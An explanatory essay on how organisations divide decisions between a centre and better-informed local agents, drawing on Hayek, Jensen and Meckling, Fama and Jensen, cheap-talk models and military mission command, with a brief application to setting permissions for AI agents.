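# Dividing decisions between a centre and local agents who know more, and what this implies for AI permissions

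## The problem of dividing decisions when knowledge is local

Delegation means that a party with authority over a decision leaves it to someone else, usually because that person knows more about the case. Economists took up the subject in the 1930s and 1940s, in a dispute over whether a government could plan a whole economy, and later applied the same ideas to firms and public bodies. Delegation is difficult because the person who knows more often wants something different from what the authority wants. The authority then has to choose which decisions to keep, which to hand over, and with what limits.

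The American bookshop chain Barnes & Noble has tried both central and local control. Before James Daunt became chief executive in 2019, executives in New York chose the titles for more than 600 shops. John Radford, who managed the shop in Idaho Falls, had to stock dozens of James Patterson and John Grisham books for which the town had little demand, and he often returned about half his inventory after a few months, according to Fox Business' *Barnes & Noble’s new boss tries to save the chain*. The selection was uniform partly because publishers gave the chain a discount for displaying their books prominently in every shop. Daunt ended those deals and gave small regional clusters of shops wide discretion over their stock (Wahba, 2026, *How Barnes & Noble CEO James Daunt tapped his indie bookstore cred*). Shop managers also gained a say in book placement and even prices, according to RetailWire,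 quoting the Wall Street Journal.

The chain has since grown, but its growth is weak evidence that delegation works. Barnes & Noble is private and publishes no accounts, so Wahba infers how well it is doing from new shops (50 in the past year) and reports of a possible stock-market listing. Daunt also cut the size of first orders, widened the range of titles and refitted many shops, and outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. The case is more useful for defining terms.

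The New York head office is the *centre*, the party that starts with authority but lacks local knowledge. Radford is a *local agent*, a subordinate who observes local conditions. A *decision right* is the recognised authority to make a given decision, and Daunt moved the right to choose which books to carry from head office to Radford. Radford sees who comes into his shop and head office does not. Economists call this *asymmetric information*, a situation in which one party knows something relevant that the other does not. Each side can have information the other lacks. Retail Brew's *How Barnes & Noble’s ‘cluster’ system balances local knowledge with corporate expertise* (2026) reports that booksellers emailed head office in 2025 to say customers kept asking for a first novel, *The Correspondent*, and head office then secured more copies from the publisher. Head office also sends the shops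 a weekly email on what is selling across the country, which no single shop could compile alone.

Radford and the chain may well have wanted the same books on the shelves. But another manager might like his shelves full because gaps embarrass him in front of customers, while the chain pays for the books that don't sell. He would then order more copies than head office would, even if head office knew the town as well as he does. A local agent's *bias* is the difference between what the agent would choose and what the centre would choose if it knew the same facts. A manager who orders 60 copies where New York would have sent 20 therefore has no bias if New York would also have sent 60 had it known that the author lives in the town.

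The centre's *commitment* is its ability to keep to an announced rule after it learns more. For example, head office might announce that shops will choose their stock, and a month later a publisher might offer a large discount for putting one title in every window. Head office needs commitment to keep letting the shops choose. Commitment is hard inside a firm because the shop manager has the right to decide only as long as head office allows it. He can't sell that right, and he has no legal claim to it if head office changes its mind.

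### Why local knowledge does not travel

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) makes the classic argument against having local agents report what they know and letting the centre decide. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek wrote the essay against the central planning of whole economies. He thought his opponents treated the economic problem as one of calculating the best use of resources from a full list of the resources, the techniques and everyone's preferences. He objected that nobody ever has all that information in one place. He accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but argued that a great deal of useful knowledge is not scientific. His examples included the shipper who makes a living from the half-empty journeys of tramp steamers and the estate agent who knows of a passing opportunity. He thought that knowing of an idle machine was as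 useful as knowing of a better technique.

Local knowledge is hard to send to a central planner, partly because the planner has to receive it as statistics. A statistician makes a total by lumping together items that differ in place, quality and other particulars, and the decision often depends on those differences. For example, a merchant who knows the total amount of empty cargo space at sea still does not know which ship has room or when it leaves.

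Time is the other obstacle. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change. If things went on as before, somebody could draw up a plan once and everyone could follow it. But a manager keeps costs down by constant small adjustments, such as finding another supplier at once when the usual one fails to deliver. A central board that had to collect and combine all the relevant facts before issuing orders would issue them too late. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make the decision.

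Hayek thought this man also needed to know enough about the rest of the economy to fit his plans to everyone else's. Hayek's solution was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users can economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or a new industry has started buying. Most decisions inside a firm have no such price, so the centre has to give local agents this wider information in some other way, as in the Barnes & Noble email.

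Foss and Foss (2008), in *Hayekian Knowledge Problems in Organizational Theory*, warn against taking Hayek's argument about national economies too far when applying it to firms. If decentralisation always made better use of dispersed knowledge, large firms could hardly exist. Foss and Foss argue that a boss can exercise authority sensibly without knowing everything a subordinate could do, much as a householder can hire a plumber without knowing the plumber's trade. In their stylised contract between an employer and an employee, the best arrangement depends heavily on what each of them knows. When only the employer can see which circumstances have arisen, and both know the available actions and their costs, an employment contract that lets the employer give orders works well. When only the employee knows the available actions and their costs, the employer has to give him discretion. For present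 purposes, Hayek's argument seems best read as a reason to hand over decisions that depend on facts the centre can't get in time, while leaving many other decisions to the centre.

Foss and Foss also recall Hayek's point from 1935, which his 1945 essay leaves in the background, that managers may have no interest in telling a planner the truth. Even a short, simple and urgent fact may not reach the centre if the person who holds it would rather the centre didn't know.

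### Assigning rights and controlling their use

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, recast Hayek's argument in terms of cost. They call knowledge *specific* if it is costly to transfer from one person to another and *general* if it is cheap to transfer, with a continuum between the two. Prices and quantities are general, while a machine operator's feel for the quirks of one machine is specific. Much scientific knowledge is also specific, because they count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, and buying a physics textbook does not give the buyer that understanding.

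They also explain why knowledge can be hard to transfer even when each piece of it is trivial. After a decision has gone wrong, it is often obvious that one sentence from the right person would have prevented the mistake, but nobody knew beforehand which sentence would matter. To be sure of sending it, the local agent would have had to send everything he knew about the shop, the customers and the suppliers, most of which the centre would never use. Fast and cheap communication does less to solve Hayek's problem than one might expect, because this whole body of knowledge would have to be transferred.

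An organisation can bring knowledge and authority together by moving the knowledge to whoever holds the decision right, or by moving the right to whoever has the knowledge. New technology can favour either course. Jensen and Meckling cite Mrs. Fields' Cookies, whose headquarters used detailed and timely data from its shops to direct them daily and even hourly. The department-store chain J.C. Penney instead used satellite television to show goods to its local managers, who then chose for themselves what to stock. Specific knowledge is not always at the bottom of the hierarchy. The chief financial officer, for example, probably knows best how the firm should finance itself.

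Jensen and Meckling argue that a firm faces two problems once it starts moving decision rights around. The *rights assignment problem* is deciding who should exercise each right. The *control problem* is ensuring that people with their own interests exercise those rights in a way that serves the organisation. Jensen and Meckling complain that Hayek assumed markets would solve both problems but never explained how. They argue that markets do so because an owner can sell a right and keep the proceeds. Rights therefore tend to pass to the people who can make the most of them, and an owner who uses a right badly bears the loss when its price falls. The manager in Idaho Falls can't sell his shelf space and keep the money, so his employer has to set rules for who decides what, measure performance and tie rewards to those measures. In *The Economics of Organizational Architecture*, Brickley, Smith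 and Zimmerman (2020) apply the same framework to a series of companies, including Barings, the British bank brought down by a single trader's losses. They conclude that a firm's measures and rewards have to match the decision rights it has handed out.

As a firm moves a decision right from the chief executive towards the person with the relevant specific knowledge, the costs of poor information fall but the costs of inconsistent objectives rise. The costs of inconsistent objectives are zero when the chief executive decides, and Jensen and Meckling assume that they rise faster with each level down the hierarchy. The best level for the right is where one more step down would add as much to these costs as it would take off the costs of poor information. Even there, the firm makes some bad decisions out of ignorance and others out of self-interest. Jensen and Meckling drew the costs as curves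 to aid intuition and did not estimate them for any firm, so a designer can use the diagram to see what to weigh but not to find the best level.

### The standard example

We can use one small model to calculate how much a centre loses in either direction for most of the questions that follow. Let θ (theta) be the right action from the centre's point of view, and suppose it is uniformly distributed, meaning it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The local agent observes θ and the centre does not. Somebody then chooses an action *a*, and the centre's loss is the squared distance from *a* to θ, (a − θ)². An error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01 and an error of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, so large errors are much worse than small ones. The local agent prefers an action that is higher than θ by a fixed amount *b*, so his ideal is θ + b and his loss is (a − θ − b)².

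In the bookshop, *a* could be the order for a new title, where 0 means no copies and 1 means 100. If θ is 0.3, a chain that knew the town would want 30 copies in this shop, while a manager with b = 0.1 would want 40.

Now let the centre decide without learning anything about θ. It has to pick one number for every case, and its average loss is

∫₀¹ (a − θ)² dθ = a² − a + 1/3 = (a − 1/2)² + 1/12.

The squared term on the right is never negative and vanishes at a = 1/2. So the centre orders 50 copies for every shop and loses 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. Any other order does worse. Ordering 70 copies, for example, would bring the average loss to about 0.123. The remaining 1/12 is the variance of θ, a measure of how widely the right action varies from case to case, and no choice of *a* can reduce it. On average, the uniform order is 25 copies away from the right one. The bias *b* does not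 affect the loss, because the centre neither consults the local agent nor lets him choose, but this also means the centre gets no benefit from his knowledge. If the centre instead leaves him entirely free, he picks θ + b and the centre loses b² every time, which is 0.01 for the manager who wants ten copies too many. The centre might do better by asking him first, but that requires a separate comparison.

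The example comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which studied a better-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. Theorists still use versions of it. *Random Cap* (2026) has a state between 0 and 1, squared losses and a constant upward bias, and it states some assumptions that are easy to overlook. The centre commits to its rule in advance. It can't pay the local agent for good choices or fine him for bad ones, and he can't leave. Real firms do use pay, which is a large part of what Jensen and Meckling mean by control. Leaving pay out isolates the question of which choices the centre should allow.

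The example also assumes that the centre knows a lot. The centre doesn't know θ, but it knows how likely the different values are, and it knows *b* exactly. Foss and Foss, following the economist Israel Kirzner, point out that Hayek had a deeper ignorance in mind, in which people don't know what they don't know. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) goes some way towards this with a centre that doesn't know how likely the different values of θ are and plans for the worst case. This change matters even for the simple calculation above. A centre that must fix one action in advance would still choose 1/2, but if the right action turned out always to be 0 or 1, its loss would be 1/4, three times the loss in the standard example.

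The same question arises when a company gives an *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions through software tools to carry out a task, access to files, accounts or money. Take an agent that handles refunds. It has processed the customer's messages and order history, which the manager who set it up has not read. Reading them all would use up most of the time he hoped to save. He can decide each refund while knowing little about it, or he can let the agent pay and accept that it may pay out more than he would. An AI agent's aims are also harder to know than an employee's. He makes this choice by setting permissions. A *permission* is an action or resource that a system technically allows an AI agent to use, such as reading a folder or issuing a refund of up to $50. It differs from a decision right, because software that can move money can do so whether or not anyone meant to give it authority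 over payments. The closest counterparts in Jensen and Meckling are the itemised budgets and fixed rules with which a head office limits a manager's options in advance. They observe that such rules, written without local knowledge, exclude good actions along with bad ones. The rules work best where the centre has the relevant knowledge or where the forbidden act, such as theft, is almost never in the centre's interest.

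## Separating goals, means and timing

Most real decisions can be divided between the centre and the local agent, though the standard example treats a decision as a single choice that belongs to one or the other. A bookshop chain can let a manager choose his stock and still set his budget, review his order before it goes to the publisher, or count the unsold copies six months later.

### Four steps in a decision

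*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps. *Initiation* is drawing up proposals, *ratification* is choosing which ones go ahead, *implementation* is carrying those out, and *monitoring* is measuring how well people did and rewarding them accordingly. Since the same person usually initiates and implements, Fama and Jensen group those two steps as *decision management*. They call the other two *decision control*. In the bookshop, the manager might propose ordering 60 copies of a novel, and a regional buyer might approve the order. The manager would then sell the books, and the buyer would later check how many were returned.

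Fama and Jensen wanted to explain how organisations survive when the people who run them don't bear the financial results. A salaried manager loses little if his project fails, because the shareholders bear the loss, so he is more likely to pursue his own interests. Fama and Jensen argue that such organisations protect themselves by having different people manage and control any one decision. A person may manage some decisions and control others, but he shouldn't have sole charge of both for the same decision. Accountants apply this rule when they recommend that a clerk who bills customers should not also record their payments, because a clerk who did both could steal a payment and hide the theft.

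The division also makes use of specific knowledge. Proposing and carrying out a decision requires detailed local knowledge, so the organisation gives those steps to the people who have it. Approving and checking decisions also requires knowledge that people at the top often lack, so Fama and Jensen expect large organisations to spread control through the hierarchy, with each level approving and checking the work of the level below. Colleagues also see much of each other's work, and their superiors can use what those colleagues know.

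The separation isn't always worthwhile. In a small firm where one person has nearly all the relevant knowledge, an outside approver would mostly add delay. Fama and Jensen expect this person to own most of the firm, so that he bears the losses from his own mistakes. Similarly, in law and accounting partnerships, a small team makes its own decisions on each case or audit, and the partners share profits and liability.

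Fama and Jensen compare large companies, partnerships, mutual funds and non-profits, and find that nearly all have a board that can approve major decisions and dismiss the top managers. This fits their theory, but they infer the benefits from these organisations' survival, and boards may be common partly because the law requires them.

### Authority and the chain of goals

Besides deciding who proposes and who approves, a superior has to decide how much his order should settle. In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), the American political scientist Herbert Simon wrote that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets someone else's decision guide his behaviour, whatever he thinks of its merits. Authority in this sense depends on the subordinate as well as the superior. Simon called the range of orders that a subordinate will accept his *zone of acceptance*, adapting an idea from the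 business executive Chester Barnard. A bookshop manager will put almost any novel on the front table if head office tells him to, but he may refuse to work every Sunday without pay. In these terms, the subordinate has discretion in the part of the zone where the superior could give an order but chooses not to.

Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) opens with the point that people at every level of an organisation go on making decisions after its general purpose is settled. He described their goals as a chain of means and ends. Each goal is an end for the levels below it and a means for the levels above, according to *Administrative behavior, theory of*, an entry in TheorizeIt, an online catalogue of theories. The bookshop chain, for example, aims to make a profit. To do that it tries to win regular customers by stocking books that suit each town, so the manager in one town orders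 60 copies of a novel. The order is his means of suiting the town, and it becomes the goal of the assistant who has to find room for the books.

The rule that "the centre sets the goal and the subordinate chooses the means" therefore doesn't divide decisions by itself, because the centre still has to decide how far down the chain of command its orders should go.

Simon also separated the value premises of a decision from its factual premises. Simonsen, in *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, quotes Simon's example of a park foreman who chooses between cutting grass, planting and repairing roads. The foreman's facts are budgets, work methods and unit costs. His values are the standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation that the law and the community have set. Evidence can show which way of mowing is cheapest, but somebody has to decree how tidy the park should be, or people have to agree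 on it. This gives the centre a reason to keep control of the higher goals even where it knows less. The foreman may understand grass far better than the town council, but that doesn't entitle him to choose between lawns and playgrounds on the town's behalf. The council still needs him to report facts that bear on that choice, such as that nobody uses the lawn.

In *Organizations and Markets*, Simon (1991) complained that economists who explained organisations only through conflicting interests and asymmetric information left out authority, identification and coordination. Identification, the tendency of members to adopt the organisation's goals as their own, would make *b* smaller in the standard example.

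### Mission command

Armies have the most developed practice of setting goals centrally and leaving means to subordinates. English-speaking armies call it *mission command*, and the German name is *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a doctrine manual, traces the idea to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806. The military historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, follows German research in dating it to 1858, when the Prince Regent told his generals to oppose premature interference by superiors. Breech-loading rifles soon strengthened the case for it, because heavier fire forced troops to spread out and more then depended on middle-ranking and junior officers. In the wars of 1864 to 1871, Prussian officers often acted without waiting for orders and sometimes made up for their superiors' mistakes. One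 Prussian prince recalled a general rebuking a staff officer who had calmly carried out an order, telling him that the king had given him his rank so that he would know when to disobey.

Conservative officers wanted binding, uniform formations because they doubted that units acting independently could concentrate their fire. The German field manual of 1888 favoured independence, but the argument continued for decades.

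The central tool is the *commander's intent*, a short statement of an operation's purpose and of the situation that should exist when it ends. It should let subordinates act without further orders when the plan fails. The U.S. Army wants soldiers two levels down to remember it easily, and warns that an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. The commander may add key tasks for the force as a whole, such as holding a piece of ground, and should give the purpose of each.

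A mission order states the mission, how the units are grouped, the commander's intent, an outline of the operation, each unit's task, and as few coordinating instructions as possible. It describes each task by who, what, when, where and especially why, but leaves out how to do it.

The list includes "when", so under mission command the subordinate chooses the means but can choose his moment only within whatever times the order fixes. How tightly the order fixes them depends on the operation. An air assault needs exact times for the flight and the landing, because several units have to act together, but the fighting on the ground afterwards needs less detail. In a pursuit, a commander who insisted on close coordination would waste chances that only the units in front can see. Economists have separate models of who should choose the moment to act.

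General Ulysses Grant divided a decision this way in April 1864, during the American Civil War, when he wrote to General William Sherman. He told Sherman to break up General Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, get as far as he could into enemy country and damage its resources for war. He left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way", but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman sent one within a week, and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops elsewhere. In Fama and Jensen's terms, Sherman initiated and implemented the plan, while Grant could still object before the campaign began.

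The army doctrine of mission command has a similar arrangement for everyday use. When they can, subordinates report what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander forbids it. If they can't reach him, or would miss an opportunity by waiting, they must depart from orders that no longer fit the situation, provided they stay within his intent. The commander still checks their work and is responsible for it. Mission command therefore gives subordinates more freedom over means, while the centre keeps much of its decision control.

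Doctrine describes what an army wants to happen, and historians doubt that it happened often. Jonathan Boff argues in *Don't Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command* that German mission command in the First World War was a fiction above the lowest levels, and that senior commanders swung between delegating and micromanaging. Stahel reports similar doubts about the Second World War from Marco Sigg, who studied three German divisions and found little independent action at the lower levels. A 1944 German training document put adherence to orders at 95% and deviation at 5%.

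Even the famous successes relied on central planning. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) describes the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in 1940. General Heinz Guderian's corps had planned and rehearsed the crossing at length. One divisional commander then pushed ahead without orders, as Guderian's intent allowed, and ended up in a narrow, exposed position. Guderian had to rush tanks across the river to save him from a French counterattack.

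Lythgoe, a U.S. Army officer, compares two Israeli campaigns. In 1956, Israeli brigades fought almost independently, with little more than mission orders and the commander's intent. Some did well, but the brigades failed to support each other and often fired on their own side. In 1967, Israeli commanders coordinated the brigades more closely and won decisively. Much else had changed between the two wars, so the comparison can't show how much the command system contributed, but it suggests that a shared purpose isn't enough to coordinate neighbouring units.

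Military writers also worry less than economists about a subordinate who wants something different. The Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command, and advises commanders to weigh trust and training when they decide how much control to impose. Lythgoe objects to the advice about trust, arguing that war is too uncertain to fight without some delegation, so a commander who does not trust his subordinates can't make up for it with tighter control. This seems too strong, because in the standard example even a fixed order given in ignorance does better than a completely free local agent whose bias is large enough. Mission command depends on training and identification to keep the bias small.

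### Rewriting a detailed order

Suppose a bookshop chain sends this order to every shop: "Order 50 copies of the new novel. On publication day, put them on the front table in two stacks facing the door. Keep them there for four weeks and then return the unsold copies." The order may suit the average shop, but in one town a book club has already chosen the novel, and in another hardly anybody buys hardback fiction. Head office could write the following instead.

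| Part of the order | New wording | Knowledge that justifies the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Readers in your town should come to rely on the shop for new fiction they enjoy. | Head office has to choose what sort of chain it wants to run. This is largely a question of values. |
| Required result | In the first month, a customer who asks for this novel can take a copy home that day. | Head office sees national demand and the publisher's advertising plans. |
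| Limits | Spend no more than $900 on the first order. Sell no copies before publication day. | Head office knows what all the shops together can afford and what it has agreed with the publisher. |
| Left to the manager | How many copies to order within the budget, where to put them, when to reorder and when to end the display. | The manager sees who comes in, what they ask for and how fast the stack shrinks. |

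At $15 a copy, the budget covers up to 60 copies. The manager with the book club might order all 60, while the other might order eight and put something else on his front table.

The new order also divides decisions about timing. Head office keeps control of the first day of sale, because one shop selling early could put the whole chain in breach of its agreement. The manager decides when to reorder and when to clear the table, since he can see the need before anyone else and his choice hardly affects other shops.

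The purpose matters most when something unplanned happens. If the publisher postpones the book by two months, the required result makes no sense for now, and a manager who knows only that result would have to ask what to do. A manager who knows the purpose can fill the table with another novel the same afternoon. Head office should still have somebody other than the manager check the result, for example from a record of requests the shop couldn't meet.

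### How the division goes wrong

A centre can write a goal in such detail that it dictates the means. If the goal were to "sell 40 copies from the front table by Saturday", the manager would have no real choice of methods. Head office could spot the problem when managers in very different towns sent in the same plan, or when managers kept asking for exceptions. It could also ask a manager to describe two substantially different ways of reaching the goal before it issued the order. If he can't, the goal is too far down Simon's chain, and head office should use the one above it.

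Some goals are so vague that the subordinate ends up setting them. By the Second World War, according to Stahel, senior German officers often pursued the operations they preferred while claiming to follow an order "to destroy the enemy". Almost any attack fits that order, so each general in effect chose the goal as well as the means. One sign of this problem is that two subordinates do incompatible things and can both cite the same order. Another is that the superior objects to what a subordinate did but can't point to anything in the order that ruled it out. The superior can correct this without prescribing methods by naming a more specific end, as Grant did when he named Johnston's army. Better wording might not have restrained the German generals, though, because their bias was large. Sigg attributed their behaviour to ambition, rivalry and an exaggerated faith in the offensive.

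A measurable target can also replace the purpose it was meant to serve. If head office judged managers by how many copies of the novel they sold in the first month, a manager could raise his figure by steering customers away from a book they would have liked better, or by selling a bulk lot to a local company at a steep discount. Measures become less reliable once people are under pressure to improve them, a pattern often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. To notice this, head office needs to collect some evidence that doesn't affect the manager's pay, such as how often customers return, and to check whether that evidence stays flat or gets worse while the target figure rises. Giving up measurement wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody could then monitor the result and the goal would become vague again.

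### Whether better communications bring control back to the centre

German officers argued between the world wars that if local discretion is a remedy for slow messages, a commander with a good radio should need less of it. The argument has some merit. The U.S. Army's field regulations of 1905 advised against detailed instructions where the situation might change before an order arrived, or where its author could not foresee the circumstances. Radio weakens both reasons, since a subordinate can describe what has happened and get a new order within minutes. Sigg found that better communications and the German habit of commanding from the front both contributed to the lack of independent action in the divisions he studied. But those divisions were mostly on the defensive, so his finding may not hold for an army on the move.

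But the commander's attention is limited too. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes on so much of other people's work that he can no longer do all of his own. If nine subordinates each face a decision every ten minutes, a commander who makes all the decisions himself has just over a minute for each, including time to hear the facts. A faster radio delivers messages sooner but doesn't give him more time to think about them.

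Lythgoe adds that the U.S. Army has tried to solve the problem by sending more information up the chain of command, and that this has largely failed. Headquarters wanted more and more reports, which the units below had to supply. He cites earlier studies and offers no measurements of his own, but Jensen and Meckling's account of why knowledge is hard to transfer would predict this failure.

Better communications justify moving a decision back to the centre when the missing fact can be stated briefly and everyone knows that it matters, such as the position of a neighbouring unit. Most decisions in a fight aren't like that, and for these a radio may be more useful for keeping the commander's intent up to date. Lythgoe points out that the intent rests on a forecast, so after some hours of fighting each subordinate may be acting sensibly on an outdated picture. He recommends a repeated cycle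 in which the commander coordinates the units and explains his intent, the subordinates act on their own initiative, and their reports let him tighten or loosen control for the next round.

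## Choosing between asking the local agent and delegating

Better communications help the centre only as far as it can trust what the local agent tells it. Instead of letting a shop manager choose his order, head office could ask him how many copies his town needs and then set the order itself. It would get some of his knowledge and keep control. Economists call his report *cheap talk* if he loses nothing by making it, nobody can verify it and it binds nobody.

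### Why a biased agent's reports become vague

The manager with b = 0.1 always wants ten copies too many. If the town needs 30 copies and head office believes whatever he writes, he will write 40. If head office learns to subtract ten, he will write 50, and so on. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) gives the general argument. If head office could work out the exact number from some code the manager used, he could get the order he wanted by sending the code for a town that needs ten more copies. So no code that reveals the exact number can last, however much head office discounts it.

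Crawford and Sobel showed that some information can still get through if the language is coarse. Suppose the manager can say only "few" or "many". Head office takes "few" to mean 0 to 30 copies and orders 15, the middle of that range. It takes "many" to mean 30 to 100 and orders 65. A manager whose town needs 20 copies wants 30. "Few" leaves him 15 short and "many" leaves him 35 over, so he says "few", which is true. If the town needs exactly 30, he wants 40, which is 25 away from either order, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. Above 30 he prefers "many". He stays honest because he can't exaggerate slightly and can only raise the order from 15 copies to 65.

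The dividing line can't be at 50. Head office would then order 25 or 75, and a manager whose town needed 45 copies would say "many", because the manager would want 55, which is closer to 75 than to 25. The line has to move down until a manager whose town is on it is indifferent between the two orders head office would then place.

The same reasoning covers any number of ranges. At a boundary x, the manager's ideal x + b must lie halfway between the two neighbouring orders, and each order sits in the middle of its range. It follows that each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges fill the scale from 0 to 1 when

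Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since w must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be below 1, which limits the number of ranges, N. With b = 0.1, the expression is 0.4 for two ranges and 1.2 for three, so the manager can credibly use at most two. With b = 0.01, he can use up to seven. Once b reaches 1/4, only one range is possible, and head office learns nothing from the report. The high ranges are the widest because head office has most reason to doubt claims of high demand.

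Within a range of width L, the average squared error is L²/12. Averaging over the N ranges, and allowing for the wider ones covering more cases, gives the centre's loss:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the centre would lose if all the ranges were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss because their widths differ. For b = 0.1, the terms are about 0.021 and 0.010, so the total loss is about 0.031.

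This result is now standard, though Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired the proof that such ranges exist in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*. The formula also assumes that the two sides settle on the most informative language available to them, but they may not. If head office ignores the manager's reports, he has no reason to write them carefully, so he may write them carelessly, which makes head office right to ignore them.

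Real reports are often exact but inflated, rather than vague. Ottaviani can explain this too, by assuming that the adviser thinks his reader may take him literally. If the manager puts the chance of that at one half, he adds 20 copies instead of ten. A shrewd head office subtracts 20 and learns the exact number, while a trusting one orders 20 too many. The manager doesn't inflate further, because a trusting head office would then order more than even he wants. The average loss over both kinds of head office is 0.020, in a calculation that allows orders above 100 copies.

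### What the centre loses under each arrangement

The table compares the loss from asking with 1/12, the loss from deciding alone, and b², the loss from leaving the manager free.

| Bias (b) | Centre decides alone | Centre asks, then decides | Local agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

With b = 0.1, head office should let the manager choose, even though he will order ten surplus copies every time. Asking him before deciding removes more than half of the loss from deciding alone, but the remaining loss is still three times the loss from the surplus copies.

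With b = 0.2, delegation is still best, but by a smaller margin. Asking now works poorly because the manager says "few" only when a town needs fewer than ten copies, and says "many" in nine cases out of ten.

With b = 0.3, head office should order 50 copies everywhere without asking the manager. His reports are worthless, and letting him place the order would lose slightly more through his bias than it would gain from his knowledge. Delegating becomes better than a fixed order when the bias falls below 1/(2√3), or about 0.289. Between 0.25 and 0.289, head office should let the manager place the order even though his reports about demand are still worthless.

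Asking isn't the best choice in any row. Ottaviani proves that in the standard example delegation beats asking whenever the report carries any information. Foerster and Habermacher describe the choice as one between losing control and losing information. Under delegation, the centre accepts a constant error of b in exchange for orders that use everything the manager knows. When the centre asks, its orders are right on average but can be very wrong in a particular town.

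The manager would also much rather decide than be asked. With b = 0.1, his average loss is zero when he decides and 0.041 when head office asks him. Head office allows for his exaggeration when it asks, so his shop still gets 50 copies on average, as it would if he had no bias. His bias only makes his reports less useful to both of them.

### When delegation beats asking

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) extended this comparison beyond the standard example. He found that a centre should delegate rather than ask as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the centre's uncertainty. According to Ottaviani's description of an earlier version, if the bias is constant and small enough, the result holds for many distributions of the right action and for any loss from a mistake that is the same in both directions and rises at an increasing rate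 as the mistake grows.

As interests converge, the loss from delegating shrinks faster than the loss from asking. If the bias b halves, the loss from delegating falls to a quarter, but the loss from asking, which is roughly b/3 for small b, falls only to about half. At b = 0.01, the loss is 0.0033 from asking and 0.0001 from delegating.

Whether to delegate depends on the centre's uncertainty as well as the size of the agent's bias. A manager who always orders ten copies too many of a new title should still make the decision when demand could be anything from 0 to 100. But if head office already knows that every town needs between 45 and 75 copies, head office should decide, because ordering 60 everywhere gives an average squared error of 75, against the manager's 100. With squared losses, delegation beats deciding alone when the bias is smaller than the standard deviation of the right action.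 This rule doesn't require demand to be uniformly distributed, but it does assume that the manager knows exactly what his town wants.

Local agents often have imperfect information. Ottaviani also considers an agent whose signal is right with probability t and otherwise worthless, and who can't tell which it is. Delegating to him still beats asking him whenever asking is informative. But delegation's advantage over deciding alone shrinks, and the bias above which the centre should decide alone falls from 0.289 to 0.289t. For an agent who is right half the time, that threshold is about 0.14.

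Asking does better than delegating in some other cases, such as when the centre doesn't know the direction of the bias. Suppose head office knows that a manager's ideal order is ten copies away from what the town needs, but can't tell whether he loves full shelves or dreads returns. When he writes 40, the town needs either 30 or 50, and if these are equally likely, head office's best order is 40. Since he gets what he asks for, he has no reason to exaggerate. Head office departs from his report only at the extremes, because it never orders fewer than ten copies or more than 90. Ottaviani calculates that it loses b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.0087 for b = 0.1, slightly less than the 0.010 it would lose by delegating.

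The centre may also be able to control how much the local agent knows. *Informational control and organizational design* reverses Dessein's ranking of delegating above asking for a centre that can limit the precision of the agent's information. In the standard example, suppose head office runs the demand survey itself and tells the manager only which quarter of the scale his town falls in. If it is the second quarter, he expects to need 37.5 copies and would like 47.5. An honest report gets him 37.5 and the next one up gets him 62.5, which is further from what he wants, so he tells the truth. The centre's loss is 0.0052, about half of what it would lose by delegating to a manager who knows everything. This works only where the centre receives the information before the agent does, and a shop manager learns much of what he knows in the shop.

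A faulty channel can also help. According to *Noisy talk*, a small amount of random error in transmission improves on ordinary cheap talk for almost every size of bias in the standard example. At b = 0.27, for instance, reports normally carry no information. But if one "many" in ten reaches head office as "few", head office knows that some "few" reports come from busy towns, so it responds to "few" by ordering 26 copies instead of almost none. Managers in the quietest towns are then willing to report "few". The loss is 0.066, compared with 0.073 under delegation. A go-between can have the same effect as the noise. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias, and for some sizes of bias this beats delegation. A direct line to the local agent is therefore not always better than an indirect one, though few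 organisations would garble their own messages on purpose.

For yes-or-no decisions, however, delegation saves a step but doesn't improve the choice, as long as head office does better by following the manager's advice than by ignoring it. If head office only has to decide whether a shop stocks a title at all, the manager will recommend it whenever he wants it. Head office will follow his recommendation, so the shop will stock the same titles as if he had decided.

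Dessein found that when the centre delegates, keeping a veto typically makes it worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because a manager who expects head office to strike out inflated orders will propose whatever it will accept, so his orders will reflect less of what he knows. The finding seems to conflict with Fama and Jensen's advice to have someone else ratify decisions. But Dessein's centre knows less than the local agent about everything that matters. A veto seems easier to justify when the person who holds it has information of his own, such as a regional buyer who has seen how the same novel sold in ten other towns.

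### Whether a centre that can make binding promises needs to delegate

A theorist could object that asking does badly in the table only because we assume the centre does whatever seems best to it after hearing the report. Suppose head office could instead bind itself to a rule and told the manager, "Report what your town needs and we will order ten copies more." He would have no reason to lie, because an honest report would get him the order he wants. The outcome would be the same as if he had placed the order himself.

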